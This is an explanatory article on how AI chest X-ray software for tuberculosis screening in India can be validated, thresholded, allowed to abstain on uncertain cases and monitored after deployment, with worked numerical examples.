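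Qure.ai describes itself as WHO-recommended for "autonomous tuberculosis screening" in *Qure.ai demonstrates how India-built AI is powering public health at population scale*. The software reads the X-ray autonomously but does not make the diagnosis, because anyone it flags still needs a molecular test. If it clears someone without symptoms, that result is effectively final.

### When the AI is the only reader

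Without the AI, many people at a screening camp would have no one to read their X-rays. Suppose 10,000 people attend screening and 50 of them have TB, close to the rate in Delhi. The Delhi study cites a national survey in which more than 40 percent of people with confirmed TB reported none of the usual symptoms, so testing only people with symptoms would find about 30 of the 50. Suppose also, using invented rates, that the AI would detect 80 percent of the remaining cases and a radiologist 90 percent.

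| Who gets a molecular test | Cases found out of 50 |
|---|---|
| People with symptoms | 30 |
| People with symptoms or an X-ray flagged by the AI | 46 |
| People with symptoms or an X-ray flagged by a radiologist | 48 |

In a village without a radiologist, accepting every answer from this AI would find 16 more cases than asking about symptoms. In a hospital with a radiologist, accepting every answer from the same AI would miss two more cases than having the radiologist read the X-rays. A warning that led the village to stop using the AI would therefore do more harm than the overreliance it was meant to prevent, unless the AI is much worse than assumed.

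False alarms also do less harm in TB screening than in most hospital work. A wrong flag usually leads to a sputum test, whereas one for lung cancer may lead to a CT scan and weeks of worry. But a village patient is less likely to get a second reading if the AI wrongly clears them, and may ignore a later cough because of the normal result. Missed cases are therefore likely to go unnoticed in the places that gain most from the software.

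### Testing on local patients and machines

A hospital can start by running the software on its own X-rays without showing the results to the treating doctors. It then compares the AI's answers with a better standard, such as molecular tests for TB or a panel of radiologists for other findings. It needs to separate the results by type of X-ray machine and group of patients, because a model can rely on shortcuts that stop working at a new hospital. For example, good results on adults imaged with a fixed machine would be weak evidence about a handheld machine or about children, such as the five-year-old patient in the disputed AIIMS report.

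Collecting enough cases is hard. With 100 confirmed TB patients and a measured sensitivity of 90 percent, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. The Delhi programme screened 192 people for each confirmed case it found, so finding 100 would take more than 19,000 X-rays. The hospital would also have to test people the AI had cleared. Using stored X-rays from known TB patients is much cheaper, but those patients probably had more advanced disease than people at a screening camp, which would make the AI seem more accurate than it is.

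One product's results are a poor guide to another's. RSNA's *AI and chest X-rays debate* describes a comparison of four generative models by a Dr Hong. The share of acceptable reports ranged from 28 to 67 percent, and the rate of hallucination, or invented findings, ranged from 5 to 55 percent. Rediff's *Experts Stress Real-World AI Evaluation For Safe Healthcare Deployment* (2026) reports that speakers at a clinical AI summit, which Gleneagles Hospital Mumbai helped to organise in October 2026, called for testing in real hospitals because good results in a pilot may not carry over.

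### Setting the threshold for the local rate of disease

The same software can be right about half of its flags in one place and almost none in another. If a share *p* of patients have the disease, the share of flags that are right is

sensitivity · p / [sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)].

The table assumes a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent.

| Patients with the disease | Flags that are right |
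|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% |

The first row is similar to the Delhi results, and the last could describe a clinic for people with a persistent cough. Whether 4 percent is acceptable depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary test. If a missed case is *k* times as bad, a test is worthwhile when the patient's chance of disease is above 1/(1 + *k*), which is about 2 percent when *k* is 50. The Delhi tests were worthwhile on average by this standard, but people just above the threshold had a lower chance of TB than the average of 5.2 percent.

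Testing capacity is another limit. At Delhi's rate, a camp that took 100 X-rays would need about 11 molecular tests for people the software flagged. Qure.ai reports that its software flagged abnormalities in 36 percent of X-rays at the Maha Kumbh Mela, a huge religious gathering. If laboratories can't keep up with the tests, health workers may find more cases in practice by raising the threshold for flagging, because the patients most likely to have TB would get their results sooner.

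Companies sometimes deliberately choose a low threshold for flagging lung nodules. South First's *X-ray machines that think* describes a system that alerts the radiologist even when it calculates only a small chance of a nodule, and lets radiologists adjust its sensitivity. Staff need to understand what such a setting does. In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Carnimeo analysed interviews about a TB screening campaign in Manila. Managers and staff stressed that they had to know the software's limitations to set thresholds and compensate for its weaknesses.

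### Letting the software abstain

Abstention means that the model declines to answer on an uncertain case and passes it to a doctor. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, summarises a study in the journal *Scientific Reports* that did this with a DenseNet-121. The model calculates its uncertainty for each finding separately, using the binary entropy of its score *p*:

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

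Entropy is highest, at 1, for a score of 0.5 and falls to 0 as the score approaches 0 or 1. A score of 0.85 for pleural effusion has an entropy of 0.61, and a score of 0.03 for pneumothorax has an entropy of 0.19. With an entropy cut-off of 0.5, the model would report that there is no pneumothorax but leave the effusion to a radiologist.

To choose the cut-off, researchers calculate the entropy of many predictions. If they want the model to answer 70 percent of the time, they set the cut-off at the entropy value that 70 percent of the predictions fall below. They can use one cut-off for all findings or a separate one for each. With a single cut-off, the model may give no answer in nearly every case of a difficult finding but answer almost every case of an easy one.

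When the model answered 70 percent of the time on the NIH X-rays, its balanced accuracy rose by 0.07 to 0.09 across four findings. Balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy, fell by 25 to 36 percent. These figures imply that it fell from roughly 27 percent to roughly 19 percent, so the answers the model gave were still often wrong. Radiologists also had to handle the other 30 percent of predictions. The improvement held up in tests across different collections of X-rays.

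Abstention catches only the errors that a model makes with low confidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model made 34 errors on 1,000 images. Of the 18 answers it withheld, 12 were wrong, but the other 22 errors got through. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, accuracy on images of the digestive tract rose from 68 to 85 percent when researchers kept only the most confident quarter of the answers. Even among those, the model missed 39 percent of the abnormal cases. A model that detects pneumothorax from a chest drain would also give a confident wrong answer for a patient whose lung has healed but whose drain is still in place.

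In *A Dirichlet Distribution-Based Trust-Adaptive Ensemble Approach for Pneumonia Classification*, Harib, Fouad and Mahmoud (2026) combined eight models for children's X-rays and added "Indeterminate" as a possible answer. Comparing several models' outputs can reveal mistakes, but not if all the models learned the same shortcut.

A screening camp may have no radiologist to take the uncertain cases. The obvious alternative is to give those people a molecular test. If the software had abstained on 30 percent of the Delhi X-rays, this would have required more than 50,000 tests, in addition to those for people it confidently flagged. A TB programme would probably have to let the software abstain far less often, and would therefore see a smaller improvement.

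### Recording the doctor's answer first

When a doctor reads the X-ray, a hospital can adopt the second-reader rule that American regulators set for mammography and have the software hide its result until the doctor has entered an answer. If the system saves both the first and the final answer, the hospital can count how often doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result.

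The rule may increase underreliance. It also takes time, and a radiologist reading 500 X-rays a day could not follow it for all of them. A hospital could require it for a random 5 percent, which at AIIMS would be about 50 X-rays a day. That would protect few patients directly, but within a few months the hospital would know whether its radiologists were relying on the AI too much or too little.

### Monitoring after deployment

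Software that passes a local test can get worse when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or the company releases an update. By the time WHO approved the six products in 2025, companies had already replaced the versions of the three products it had evaluated. Hospitals therefore need to record the software version with each result and repeat the local test after an update.

The easiest warning sign to track is a change in the share of X-rays that the software flags. If a programme normally flags 10.9 percent, it should flag about 109 in a batch of 1,000, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 80 or above 140. A machine that flags 200 needs checking, although the cause could also be a real outbreak. Tracking how many flagged people get tested is also useful. In Delhi, 1,511 did not complete the molecular test, and at the average rate about 79 of them would have had TB.

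Neither number measures missed disease, so someone has to check X-rays that the software has cleared. If a radiologist reads 300 of these, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes, the true error rate among cleared X-rays is probably below 1 percent. That would be a useful check at AIIMS, but it is not precise enough for TB screening, where fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared people may have TB.

India's TB programme may have a better way to check the software. The Central TB Division tells hospitals to record all their routine chest X-rays in Ni-kshay, the national TB database, which also holds patients' treatment records. If the programme also stored the software's results there, it could count how many people were diagnosed with TB within, say, six months of an all-clear. The count would not give an exact sensitivity, because some of these people would have become ill after the X-ray, and some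 people the software missed would never be diagnosed. But a cluster of cases from one district or one type of machine would show where to look for a fault, without another round of screening.
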